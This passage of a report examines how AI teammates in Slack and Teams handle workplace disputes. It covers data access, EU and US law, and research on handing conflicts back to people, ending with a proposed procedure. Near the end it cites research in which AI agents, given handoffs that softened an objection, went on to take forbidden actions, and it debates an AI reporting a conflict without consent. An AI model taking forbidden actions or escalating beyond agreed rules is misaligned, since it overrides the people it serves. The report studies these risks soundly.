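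If Claude's access depended on the asker's rights, the head of sales might get a better-documented case in a conflict than the specialist, because senior people can usually open more files than junior ones. Shared access at least gives both sides the same material. The least-privileged setting is the best of these options for a channel where people are likely to argue. It also gives both sides the same documents, and it gives nobody a file they had no right to read.

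Members can also bring in their own files. In June, Anthropic wrote that a shared channel could never become a way into private documents, because Claude used nobody's personal credentials there. It has since added personal connectors, which let Claude use a member's own tools for that member's requests. Claude first asks the member for permission in a message only they can see. If they choose "Allow with review", they approve each result before it appears in the channel. This is close to the review step that the Spritz paper recommends, but it covers only results from the member's own tools, so a doubt that the specialist types into the thread is still visible to the channel immediately.

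If she chooses plain "Allow", an automatic check holds back only results that look sensitive, such as personnel records or privileged legal material. Anthropic calls this "a screen, not a guarantee" and warns that the check doesn't account for whether other people in the channel have the same access.

### Facilitator in Microsoft Teams

Microsoft's closest equivalent is its Facilitator agent, which works in meetings. It takes shared notes, lists decisions and open questions, keeps time and answers questions in the meeting chat. These tasks mostly belong to the notifying and structuring steps on the ladder of intervention.

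| | Claude Tag | Facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Slack channels, threads and direct messages | Scheduled Teams meetings |
| Who can stop it | Any member, by default | Organisers and presenters |
| What it draws on | The channel, public channels, and tools an administrator connects | The agenda, chat, transcript and shared documents, plus web search |
| Who sees the output | Everyone in the channel | Everyone in the meeting except external participants |
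| Who can change its record | Any member can change the channel's notes | Any participant can edit the meeting notes |

Who can stop the agent matters most in a conflict. A junior employee who only attends the meeting can't turn Facilitator off, and Microsoft says that turning it off doesn't remove notes it has already taken. Any participant can edit those notes afterwards. If the product team's meeting ends with "legal to confirm before launch", either side could later soften that line, so the team should agree on which version counts.

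Facilitator tags an absent participant in the chat after people have mentioned them several times, which could make a quarrel worse. The tag is helpful if the person is needed for a decision. But if the sales team has spent ten minutes complaining about the compliance specialist, the tag may bring her into the chat to read the complaints.

Microsoft says Facilitator's notes are saved in the online storage of whoever started it. If a salesperson started it, the record of the dispute is in the salesperson's folder. In a notice to administrators about the first version of the notes, Microsoft warned that a "highly confidential" label on a meeting would not carry over to them, and it suggested not using Facilitator where people would discuss sensitive information. Facilitator can't yet join meetings held in a Teams channel, but Microsoft (2026) plans to allow this from early February 2027.

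Microsoft 365 Copilot, the personal assistant in the same suite, retrieves only what the person asking may open, which is the opposite of Claude Tag's approach. That avoids the confused deputy problem, but the assistant mainly serves one person at a time. Two people in a dispute who each consult it could receive different facts and have no shared summary to correct.

### No product rules for disputes

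Anthropic's instructions cover when Claude responds and who can restrict it, but neither they nor Microsoft's guide to Facilitator set a rule for disagreements between members. Neither document requires the agent to stop when someone makes an accusation, to get both sides' consent before summarising, or to hand the matter to a particular person. The designers presumably expect each company to decide.

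A company can write such rules for Claude Tag itself, but if it saves "don't summarise personal disputes" in the channel's memory, any member can delete the rule during a dispute. Instructions that an administrator sets for the channel are safer, because ordinary members can't change them. A thread keeps the instructions it started with, so a rule the company adds halfway through an argument takes effect only in a new thread.

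Instructions are also weaker than access limits. The network proxy blocks any request to a system the channel has no permission to use, whatever anyone types. An instruction such as "don't mention personnel matters" works only if the language model applies it correctly each time. If a leak would do serious harm, the company should deny the agent access to the file rather than rely on an instruction.

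### What Claude could use in the privacy dispute

The shared channel is the simplest source. Claude can read its own thread and the channel's history, and anyone there can ask for a summary. But if someone first calls Claude halfway through a thread, it receives only part of that thread, and Anthropic advises users to restate anything critical. A summary of a long argument could therefore miss the specialist's original objection and include only the irritable messages that followed. Anyone can also steer work in progress, so a salesperson who requested a summary could then reply "focus on the revenue options." In a fair procedure, both sides would restate their case in a new thread before anyone asks for the summary.

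If the specialist tells Claude in a direct message that she is no longer sure the law forbids the plan, that conversation stays separate from the channel, and Claude needs her approval to post from it to a channel. This keeps her doubt from the sales team quite well but protects her less from her employer. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle* explains that direct messages leave a stored transcript just as channel threads do, and companies on the Enterprise plan can read session transcripts if they have enabled the Compliance API. She should assume that the company could read hers.

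Her personnel file could reach the channel in two ways. An administrator might connect the personnel system to the channel, and then any member could ask about her. Or the director, who has access to her file, might ask Claude in the channel whether anyone had complained about her before, and let it use the director's own connector. The check for sensitive material should then hold the answer back, but the director sees it and can still approve it for posting.

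An earlier quarrel is much easier to find. Claude can search the channel's history and, unless an administrator has narrowed the setting, every public channel in the workspace. It can also reread transcripts of its own past sessions in the channel, which keep messages that were later deleted from Slack. If the salesperson posted the insult about blocking everything in a thread where Claude was working, then deleted it ten minutes later, a colleague could in principle still ask Claude to look back and describe it. A quarrel in a private channel is safer because workspace search doesn't cover private channels.

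The records are more scattered than the launch announcement suggested. It promised administrators a log of everything Claude had done, "along with who requested each task". In its current guide to auditing, Anthropic states that no such log of every task and requester exists. What exists is spread over several places:

- Everyone in the channel can read the threads where Claude works, and can ask what it remembers.
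- Owners, the top administrators of the company's Claude account, can see scheduled tasks, memory files and a list of network requests, which may be incomplete.
- Administrators of connected systems can see what Claude's accounts did there.
- Companies with the Compliance API can read transcripts, including people's prompts and Claude's replies.

So the specialist can see what her colleagues ask Claude in the shared channel, but not what a manager asks about her in a private one. A manager could ask Claude to collect every public thread in which she blocked a campaign. Doing this by hand with Slack's search would take an afternoon, and that effort has probably protected many people from casual investigations.

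### Inferring emotions: words, voices and faces

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Two days after the ban began to apply, the European Commission published guidelines on it. They matter for an AI teammate because they limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which come from a person's body or physical behaviour. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, by the law firm CMS, explains that a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track whether its employees are angry, but that a system that works only from written text falls outside the ban. The law firm Freshfields adds that the guidelines extend the ban to inferring intentions, and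 that biometric data include facial expressions, posture and keystroke patterns.

In a chat channel, this means an AI may score the words "you block everything and enjoy it" for hostility but may not infer anger from how fast and unevenly the salesperson typed them. Hello Kitty, the imagined AI teammate that used emotional cues to guide decisions, would be illegal if it watched faces and probably legal if it read only the chat, though the person whose mood it tracked might feel much the same either way.

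The rule is less clear for meetings. A system that judges anger from someone's tone of voice is banned. The guidelines' reasoning suggests that a system that reads only the transcript is allowed, even though the words began as speech, because it doesn't use pitch or volume. Relying heavily on that reasoning is risky. The guidelines don't bind courts, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes, and the article containing the ban doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission took the biometric condition from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system.

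The exceptions won't help most employers. The Commission reads the safety exception narrowly, and general monitoring of stress or burnout at work doesn't qualify, so a company can't justify an anger detector by arguing that conflict is bad for people's health. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that detecting tiredness in a pilot or driver is allowed without an exception, because the guidelines treat tiredness as a physical state, not an emotion.

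### When an AI teammate counts as high-risk

The AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which include several uses in employment. One category covers AI that a company intends to use for decisions on promotion, dismissal or the terms of work, for allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or traits, or for monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour.

Whether the product belongs in that category depends on its intended use, not its name. Summarising an argument about customer data is probably not high-risk. Counting who interrupts whom and sending the figures to managers probably is, and so is reassigning work because the AI has judged one colleague harder to work with. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles individuals. A company can also make a general-purpose agent high-risk by instructing it to rate employees'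 conduct, and may then take on the legal duties of the system's provider as well as those of its user.

The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for employment systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that the delay did not weaken the requirement of human oversight.

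The Act's human oversight rules require more than having a person make the final decision. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The employer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Claude Tag's stop button would meet only a small part of these requirements. If an AI sent the director a conduct report on the compliance specialist, the director would also need enough time and information to disagree with it.

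From the same date, employers will also have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A bot that posts under its own name easily complies, but the specialist can know that Claude is a machine and still not know who can read her transcript.

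### Data protection: purpose and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills much of this gap because it already covers any personal data an AI teammate reads, whether or not the system is high-risk.

Its most useful principle for conflicts is purpose limitation, which requires an employer to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. If the company told its staff that Claude would read the channel to help with project work, summarising the arguments about the campaign fits that purpose. Searching the same messages a year later for evidence that the specialist is uncooperative is much harder to defend. A separate principle, data minimisation, limits the company to the data the purpose requires, which excludes her sick leave record when the purpose is deciding which customers to contact.

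Asking an employee for consent usually won't solve the problem, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given and European regulators doubt that it can be when an employer asks for it. Employers therefore tend to rely on other legal grounds, such as a legitimate interest that they have weighed against the employee's rights. So an employee's consent to an AI mediator may matter to the mediation but have little legal weight.

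The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Disciplining the specialist would fall under this rule, but approving the campaign wouldn't, because that isn't a decision about an individual. Two of the rule's exceptions still give people the right to have a person review the decision and to contest it.

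A manager's signature may not be enough to avoid the rule on automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Schufa, a German credit agency that scored people's likelihood of repaying loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply if a personnel department routinely follows an AI's rating of who caused a conflict. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the article on automated decisions, so companies should check the current wording before writing their own rules.

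Disputants also have a right to see their own data. Either side could ask the company for what the AI's records say about them, although the company must protect other people's rights when it answers. An employer that lets an agent keep detailed notes on a quarrel should therefore expect both parties to read some of them one day. Neither party can count on the confidentiality a mediator would owe them.

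### What a German works council can block

German employees can have a say in the rules through a works council, a body they elect to represent them. Under the Works Constitution Act, the council must agree before an employer introduces technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed to" as covering any equipment capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

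An agent that stores transcripts of named employees' messages very likely meets this test. A tool may fall outside it if the employer can't see how staff use it. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they typed and so gained no new means of monitoring them. That argument would be much weaker for Claude Tag, because the company holds the account and may be able to read the transcripts.

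Co-determination is the best existing way to agree on rules before anybody knows whom they will help. A works council could insist that the company never use transcripts in appraisals, delete them after 30 days, and tell employees whenever someone reads theirs. But it can't waive the law's minimum protections. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that agreements between employers and works councils must comply with the GDPR's main principles. Many smaller German companies have no works council, so their staff have nobody to negotiate these rules for them.

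### The American contrast

American employers have much more freedom to monitor. Federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant consents, and companies can usually read messages on their own systems, especially if their policies warn employees that they do. Some states are stricter. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email, phone calls or internet use. No federal law matches the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work.

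A company with staff in Berlin and Chicago could therefore lawfully run the same agent under two sets of rules. That would work badly when a German specialist and an American salesperson write in the same thread. The simplest solution is to apply the stricter rules to everyone in a shared channel, which also avoids giving one side of a dispute better protection than the other.

### The argument over broad access

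Anthropic makes the employers' case for broad access well. It found in its own offices that each system it connected made the others more useful, because Claude could combine a Slack thread, a document and a database query in one answer. It also reports that the teams that get the most from Claude grant it generous access from the start. Giving the agent its own accounts also makes it easy to cut off its access everywhere at once. This evidence comes from a company that sells the product, but the basic point is believable, because an AI can't tell the product team that the lawyers answered its question in March if it can't open the legal guidance.

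Records can also protect employees. If someone posts a threat and deletes it, the transcript may be the only proof. An employer with a duty to investigate harassment has a good reason not to let the people in a dispute erase everything.

The workers' case against broad access begins with how constant reading affects people. TNW's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* predicts that employees will scrutinize an AI "that is always listening". Some of Team Agent's users reacted by moving sensitive discussions elsewhere. Broad access then defeats its purpose, because the agent sees more files but fewer of the conversations that matter.

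Employees supply most of the material, but the company chooses the tools, holds the records and decides who may search them. An employee who speaks freely today therefore has to trust future managers as well as current ones. That may seem a small risk on an ordinary working day, but it is the main one during a conflict, because each side is already wondering how its words might look later.

These arguments partly concern different kinds of information. The employers' reasons are strong for documents about the work, such as legal guidance, project plans and sales figures, but weak for documents about people, such as appraisals, medical notes and old quarrels, which rarely help a team choose between options. A company could give Claude broad access to work documents and no access to documents about people, and lose very little. Harassment investigations need records about people, but an investigator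 can request them without giving an agent in the team's channel access to them.

### Permission, law and agreement

Before an AI teammate uses information in a dispute, three separate tests apply: the product must allow the use, the law must allow it, and the disputants must have agreed to it. Passing one test is little evidence of passing the others.

| Information | Claude Tag | EU law | The disputants |
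|---|---|---|---|
| The team's thread | Any member can ask for it | Usually fine for helping with the work, doubtful for a later appraisal | Should agree to a summary and be able to correct it |
| The specialist's direct message | Stays separate unless she approves a post | The company would need a proper purpose for reading or sharing it | Only she can agree, preferably to the exact words |
| Her personnel file | Possible if an administrator or a member connects it | Very hard to justify for an argument about a campaign | Her agreement would probably not make it lawful |
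| An earlier quarrel | Possible if it took place in this channel or a public one | Depends on why the company wants it and how old it is | Both people involved should agree to reopen it |
| Anger in someone's voice | Not among its documented functions | Banned at work, apart from the medical and safety exceptions | Agreement makes no difference |

An action can pass some of these tests and fail others. The ban on an AI listening for anger in two colleagues' voices would still apply even if both agreed to it. An old public thread might pass the first two tests and still be a serious mistake to bring up, as with the salesperson whose last two campaigns the legal department had blocked.

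Two people who settle a dispute may both want the AI's record of their argument deleted, and data protection law favours not keeping personal data longer than necessary. But Anthropic offers no control that deletes a single thread's transcript. Their company can delete the whole channel's data, ask Anthropic for help or, on the Enterprise plan, set a period of at least 30 days after which inactive sessions are deleted. That period applies to every channel, and nobody is notified when the transcript is deleted. An AI teammate should therefore not promise confidentiality or deletion at the start of a dispute, even if both people ask for it, unless an administrator has confirmed that the company can keep the promise.

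## Handing the conflict back to people

Researchers have hardly tested how an AI should pass a team conflict back to people. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents and found that most research concerns topics such as assigning roles, delegating tasks and building a shared understanding of the work. The best evidence on handoffs comes from driving, hospitals and customer service, so applying any of it to a conflict between colleagues is an inference. That evidence also helps a little in deciding what should trigger a handoff, but it doesn't establish which decisions belong to people or what the AI may read.

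### Why people take over badly

People who leave a task to a machine lose track of what is going on. According to the National Academies, this happens because people are poor at monitoring, often get too little information from automated systems, and are less engaged when they have less to do. They also use the free time for other work. More automation therefore tends to improve results when everything goes well but make failures worse, which researchers call the "lumberjack effect". People overseeing a more reliable system are also less likely to be ready when it fails.

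The product director in the privacy dispute could easily end up in this position. If the AI has handled six small disagreements well, she has little reason to read the seventh. When it asks her to step in, she may not know that the compliance specialist has already raised the same objection three times.

Road tests show that a request for a driver to take over can come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars in situations that their automated steering couldn't handle. One car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before. Drivers need about 2.7 seconds on average to react, so a driver who relied on the request would usually still be reacting when the car left its lane.

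Giving drivers more warning before they must take over helps only up to a point. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that drivers with too little time tend to overreact, while drivers who get a request very early may take it for a false alarm. An earlier review found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Some drivers are also much slower than average, so a system designed for the average driver gives them too little time.

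The director probably also needs enough time to understand the situation, though the timings in seconds don't apply to a chat channel, where the director may have a day to respond. An AI that waits until Thursday evening to ask for a decision about a Friday launch creates a similar problem to a car that returns control to its driver too late.

Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, because putting hands back on the wheel can be little more than a reflex. Similarly, clicking "accept" on a handoff may show only that the director saw the message.

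The wording of the request matters too. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* describes earlier experiments in which drivers took over faster when the system indicated what to do, and were more aware of the situation when it gave them more information about the hazard. "The team needs your help" would be a poor request to the director because it doesn't describe the problem. A better one would be "Sales and compliance disagree about whether the campaign may use purchase histories, and the launch is on Friday."

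### What hospitals learned about handoffs

The best evidence that a better handoff can prevent harm comes from hospitals. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer and colleagues tested a programme called I-PASS at nine hospitals that train paediatricians. The name stands for the five parts of a handoff between shifts, and each part has a rough equivalent in a dispute.

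| I-PASS | In the hospital | In the privacy dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How urgent the matter is, and whether anyone is at risk |
| Patient summary | What has happened and the current plan | The question, each side's position and what the team has tried |
| Action list | What the next doctor must do | Who must do what, such as getting an answer from the legal department |
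| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and how to respond | What to do if there is no answer by Thursday |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points back | The person taking over restates the dispute to both sides |

Starmer and colleagues compared the six months before the programme with the six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Harm from preventable errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Harm that doctors couldn't have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were easier to treat. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

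The study can't show how much the five headings contributed, because the doctors also received training and feedback. It compared the same hospitals before and after the intervention, so other changes may have helped. Errors didn't fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, although handoffs improved at all of them. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung et al., 2022) found that handoffs were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and the complications measured hadn't changed significantly. A team could therefore have complete records of its conflicts and still handle them badly.

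The receiver's restatement is the part most worth copying because only it tests whether the next person has understood. In a dispute, both sides also need a chance to correct the restatement. One doctor can usually tell whether another has repeated the plan correctly, but the sales team and the specialist may disagree about whether the director's version is fair.

### What happens when a person takes over from a chatbot

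Customer service is closer to a team conflict because the person taking over may face someone who is already angry. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. About half were randomly assigned to supervise an AI that handled some of their chats. Sometimes an algorithm called the worker in because the question was too hard for the AI or the customer seemed frustrated, and sometimes the worker stepped in first.

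The researchers compared these chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start. They treated their logarithmic estimates of chat length as percentages without converting them, so the table shows the converted percentages.

| Who or what started the takeover | Chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week with the same problem | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, question too hard | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
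| Algorithm, frustrated customer | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| The worker | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (not quite significant) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody, the AI finished alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Workers who took over from the AI made up for its lack of knowledge quite well, but they did much worse once the customer was frustrated. In those chats they replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions, though they showed as much empathy as in other takeovers. The researchers suggest that the workers had given up on customers they thought they couldn't win back. These takeovers also tended to come late in the chat.

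This evidence for early intervention is weaker than it looks, because the study randomly assigned the workers but not the kinds of takeover. Some of the frustrated customers would have become angry with a human too, and matching chats by topic, customer and worker can't correct for that. Still, a director alerted after two days of insults will plausibly put less effort into the dispute than one who joined when people were still discussing customer data.

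A handoff trigger can also respond to pressure when no handoff is needed. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated customers. When a customer kept pushing after the agent had given its decision, 31.2% of conversations ended in a handoff to a person, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. Of those 179 handoffs, 152 were mistakes. An AI teammate with the same weakness could bring in the director just because a salesperson kept pushing.

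An AI that waits for repeated failure may hand off too late. In *Effectiveness of conversational script optimization by intelligent consultation robots*, a vaccination clinic's robot transferred people only if they asked for a person or after three repeated queries. When the clinic stopped mentioning that people could ask for a person, the robot handled more queries alone. But the researchers warn of "silent dropouts", people who give up before they reach the limit. In a team, the specialist may stop replying long before the third failure, so the AI should say from the start how to reach a person.

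According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), the commercial products Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce give the next person the conversation history at a transfer, and Intercom's Fin can add a summary. The documentation for these products doesn't show that anyone checks whether the next person has understood this information.

### How a summary can weaken an objection

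A summary that mentions every objection can still change what happens next if it makes one sound less serious. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that pass work to each other. In one example, a reviewer finds that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document.

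When a handoff was worded to leave the problem for someone else to deal with later, the objection lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of damaged handoffs by restoring four facts: that work must stop, what has to happen first, who can approve it, and what people may do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

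The recipients were AI agents told to rely on the handoff, so these rates probably overstate the danger for a director who can ask questions. But the handoffs were already flawed when the recipients got them. An AI could make the same mistake in the privacy dispute by reporting that "compliance has some concerns about approval" when the specialist wrote that the campaign must not use the data without approval.

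Sun and colleagues knew that every objection in their tests was valid. That is a large difference from the privacy dispute, where the salesperson may deny that the campaign needs approval at all. The record should then include both the specialist's view that the campaign needs approval to go ahead and the salesperson's disagreement, without requiring the AI to decide who is right.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) examines how to handle two conflicting accounts. Thirteen students played a game with unfinished tasks and wrote reports for whoever might continue. The researchers' system combined each report with the game's log, tracked where each fact came from, and flagged contradictions. The researchers estimated that the combined reports would save the next player more searching than either source alone, but they did not test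 the reports with a next player.

With an older language model, this method also added far less false information than asking the model to summarize both sources. A newer model did about as well without the method. Better models may therefore make fewer factual mistakes in a handoff, but the game had a true state to check against. In a team conflict, a chat log can show that the specialist typed "fine" on Tuesday, but not whether she agreed or was just tired of arguing.

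About a third of what the students wrote was advice and warnings that weren't in any log. This is a good reason to let each side of a dispute write its own position instead of only correcting the AI's version.

### A handoff procedure for the privacy dispute

A conflict is harder to hand over than a car or a patient because the people taking over may be the disputants themselves, and they may disagree about the summary as strongly as about the campaign. The procedure below is a proposal for dealing with both problems, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

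The AI first has to know when to stop.

| Condition | In the privacy dispute | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Either side asks for a person | The two sides themselves, or the director if either prefers |
| Objection | Either side no longer wants the AI involved | The same |
| Deadlock | Two working days pass without a decision | The director |
| Threat or harassment | Someone threatens or abuses the specialist | A trained contact outside the team |
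| Legal question | The team needs to know whether the law allows the plan | The legal department, for that question only |
| Repeated failure | The two sides have rejected two of the AI's summaries or suggestions | The director |

A person can request a handoff without giving a reason or getting the other side's agreement. The AI would treat silence as a deadlock only after the two days, so that no one could force a handoff just by persisting. The team should choose the length of that period and shorten it when a deadline is close. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, has the agent give a reason when it stops, such as insufficient evidence or a limit on its authority. The team would then know whether to look for a missing fact or for a person with the power to decide.

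The company should name each recipient and their substitute before any dispute begins. Naming "the personnel department" isn't enough, because everyone there can assume that a colleague has taken the case.

The AI then drafts a record with five parts:

- The issue: "May Friday's campaign use customers' purchase histories?" If the two sides can't agree on the question, both versions go in.
- The positions: each side's own words, at the same maximum length. Each side approves its own part and can't edit the other's.
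- Conditions: anything that one side believes must happen first, who could approve it, what the team can do meanwhile, and whether the other side accepts the condition.
- Steps tried: what the AI and the team have done, with links to the thread.
- Matters withheld: a fixed sentence stating that the record leaves out anything people told the AI in private.

The last sentence should be the same in every record, whether or not anyone spoke to the AI privately. If it appeared only when there was something to hide, the sales team could guess that the specialist had confided a doubt.

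Approval of the record needs a time limit, perhaps half a working day. Otherwise someone who benefits from delay could block the handoff by never approving it. If the limit passes, the AI sends the record anyway, notes that one side has not approved it, and links to what that person wrote in the thread instead of paraphrasing it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent suggest next steps, labelled as suggestions, when it escalates a problem. That is sensible for a failed software task, but in a dispute the director would read the AI's suggestions before hearing either side. The AI should therefore leave them out unless both sides want them.

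The handoff is complete only when a named person accepts it. The director would accept by writing a sentence or two in the thread about what she thinks the dispute is, what she will do and by when. Both sides could correct her. Until she accepts, the AI's notice should read "Nobody has taken this over yet". This guards against the kind of silence that followed Team Agent's reaction to a call for help.

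Afterwards the AI stops mediating. It may fetch a document or remind people of a date, but only in the shared thread, and it doesn't advise the director privately. If someone finds a mistake in the record, the AI corrects it there. It starts mediating again only if both sides and the director ask it to.

### A handoff that ends in a settlement

On Tuesday afternoon, the specialist writes that she wants a person to take over, and asks for the director. The AI stops and drafts the record. It writes that she "has concerns about legal approval", and she changes this to "the campaign must not use purchase histories until the legal department approves". The salesperson adds that the company's newsletter already uses the same data. The specialist disputes this, so the record includes both statements.

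The director accepts on Wednesday morning. She writes that she has to choose between launching on Friday with the data and cancelling the launch. The salesperson corrects her, saying the campaign could start without the data but would target customers less precisely. Without the restatement, the director might have spent two days on a choice she didn't have to make.

She asks the legal department, which replies on Thursday that the company may legally use purchase histories only for customers who agreed to marketing. This narrows the dispute but doesn't end it, because the specialist still worries about how those customers will react. The director asks the two of them to try once more, without the AI. They agree to start with a tenth of those customers and look at complaints after a month.

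The AI posts the agreement, both people confirm the wording, and the AI sets a reminder for the review. The director never has to impose a decision, though her power to do so may have helped.

### When the manager is part of the dispute

The same procedure can fail badly if the director has taken a side. Suppose she has promised her boss the campaign's revenue and written in the thread that compliance should "stop looking for problems". After two days of deadlock, the AI would follow its rule and send the conflict to her.

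The specialist objects that the director is a party to the dispute. An AI has no good way to judge this, so it shouldn't try. Under the procedure, an objection from either side sends the conflict to the substitute, in this case the head of operations. Each side can object only once, which stops people from rejecting one recipient after another until they get one who favors them. The substitute must not share the director's revenue target or report to her.

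The director now has the same rights as the other disputants. She writes her own position and can correct the restatement, but she can't cancel the handoff or tell the AI to rewrite the record. An administrator has to set these limits in advance.

The head of operations accepts the questions and separates them. The legal department again answers the legal question, and she decides the rest herself. The campaign will launch without purchase histories, and the company will reconsider after the next quarter. The director's remark about the specialist is a separate matter. The specialist can complain about it to the personnel department, and the campaign record won't mention the complaint.

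The conflict is still unresolved in this version. The director disagrees and still writes the specialist's appraisal. A handoff can move one decision to someone without a stake in it, but it can't change who the specialist works for. The company could have someone outside the team review the specialist's next appraisal. In a small company where everyone answers to the director, the person who takes the director's place may have to be an outside mediator or a board member.

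### If nobody accepts

A recipient may be ill, busy or unwilling to get involved. The AI should ask the substitute after a fixed time, such as four working hours, and then tell both sides that nobody has accepted. It shouldn't resume mediating, since a rule already required it to stop. It shouldn't keep messaging more senior people until one answers either, because that would involve people neither side chose.

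The team still needs to know what happens to the campaign while people decide. Under CHAP, an agent can ask a person a question and use a default answer if no reply comes in time. That works when the agent needs to know which of a customer's two orders to cancel. But in a conflict, the default decides who wins if nobody replies. If the campaign goes ahead unless someone stops it, any delay in replying benefits the sales team.

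A better default is to postpone whichever step is harder to undo. The company can use purchase histories next week, but it can't take back messages it has already sent. Because this default favours the specialist and gives her a reason to delay, the pause should have an end date on which a more senior person, named in advance, has to decide. Handoffs that no one accepts should also count as failures of the procedure. If directors regularly ignore handoffs, the company isn't providing the human decisions it promised its staff.

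Someone must respond to a threat in less than four hours, so the contact for threats needs a phone number that somebody always answers. The AI should give that number to the person at risk immediately.

### May an AI escalate without consent?

Most escalation does not need both disputants to agree at the time, because either can start it alone and the team accepted the two-day rule before the dispute. The hard case is when an AI tells someone outside the team about a conflict without a request or an agreed rule that applies.

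In ordinary disputes, an AI teammate shouldn't decide on its own when to hand the conflict back to people. The workshop participants in Germany and Japan wanted people to control the handoff, and detectors raise too many false alarms. The Alibaba results are another reason for doubt, since the takeovers that an algorithm started because of frustration went worst.

The best argument against requiring consent is that the people who most need help may be unable to ask for it. When a manager threatens a junior employee in a private thread, her only witness is the AI. If she is too frightened to consent, requiring her consent before the AI acts protects the manager.

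The calculation used earlier for stepping in also supports an exception for serious threats. The AI needed to be 90% certain before telling the director about a quarrel, but a threat of violence reverses the balance of benefit and harm. If reporting a real threat does ten times as much good as a false report does harm, reporting is worthwhile when the threat has more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being real. The tenfold ratio is only an illustration, but any plausible ratio would give a low threshold.

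A low threshold means that many reports will be wrong, including some about jokes between friends, so the exception is acceptable only if a false report does little harm. The AI would send the original message, with enough of the thread to understand it, to a trained person outside the employees' line of management. It would not add a judgement of anyone's character. That person would speak to the employee at risk first, and if the message turned out to be a joke, the report would stay out of everyone's personnel file. The company must also tell staff about the exception before they use the channel.

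Harassment is harder to handle when there is no immediate danger. Reporting it against the target's wishes can expose her to retaliation and take away her choice of when to act. The AI could instead tell her privately whom she can contact and offer to save the messages. But harassers often have more than one target, and an employer may have a legal duty to act on what it knows. Before a company installs an AI, its lawyers should determine whether the company legally "knows" something that only the AI has read.

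If the specialist gives in and everyone agrees to use the data illegally, nobody is left to ask for a handoff, and the customers aren't in the channel to object. The AI can refuse to prepare the data and explain why in the thread. It could also send the legal question to the legal department, provided the team has known from the start that unanswered legal questions go there. This still escalates the matter against the team's wishes at the time, but it passes on a question about the campaign without reporting anyone's behaviour.
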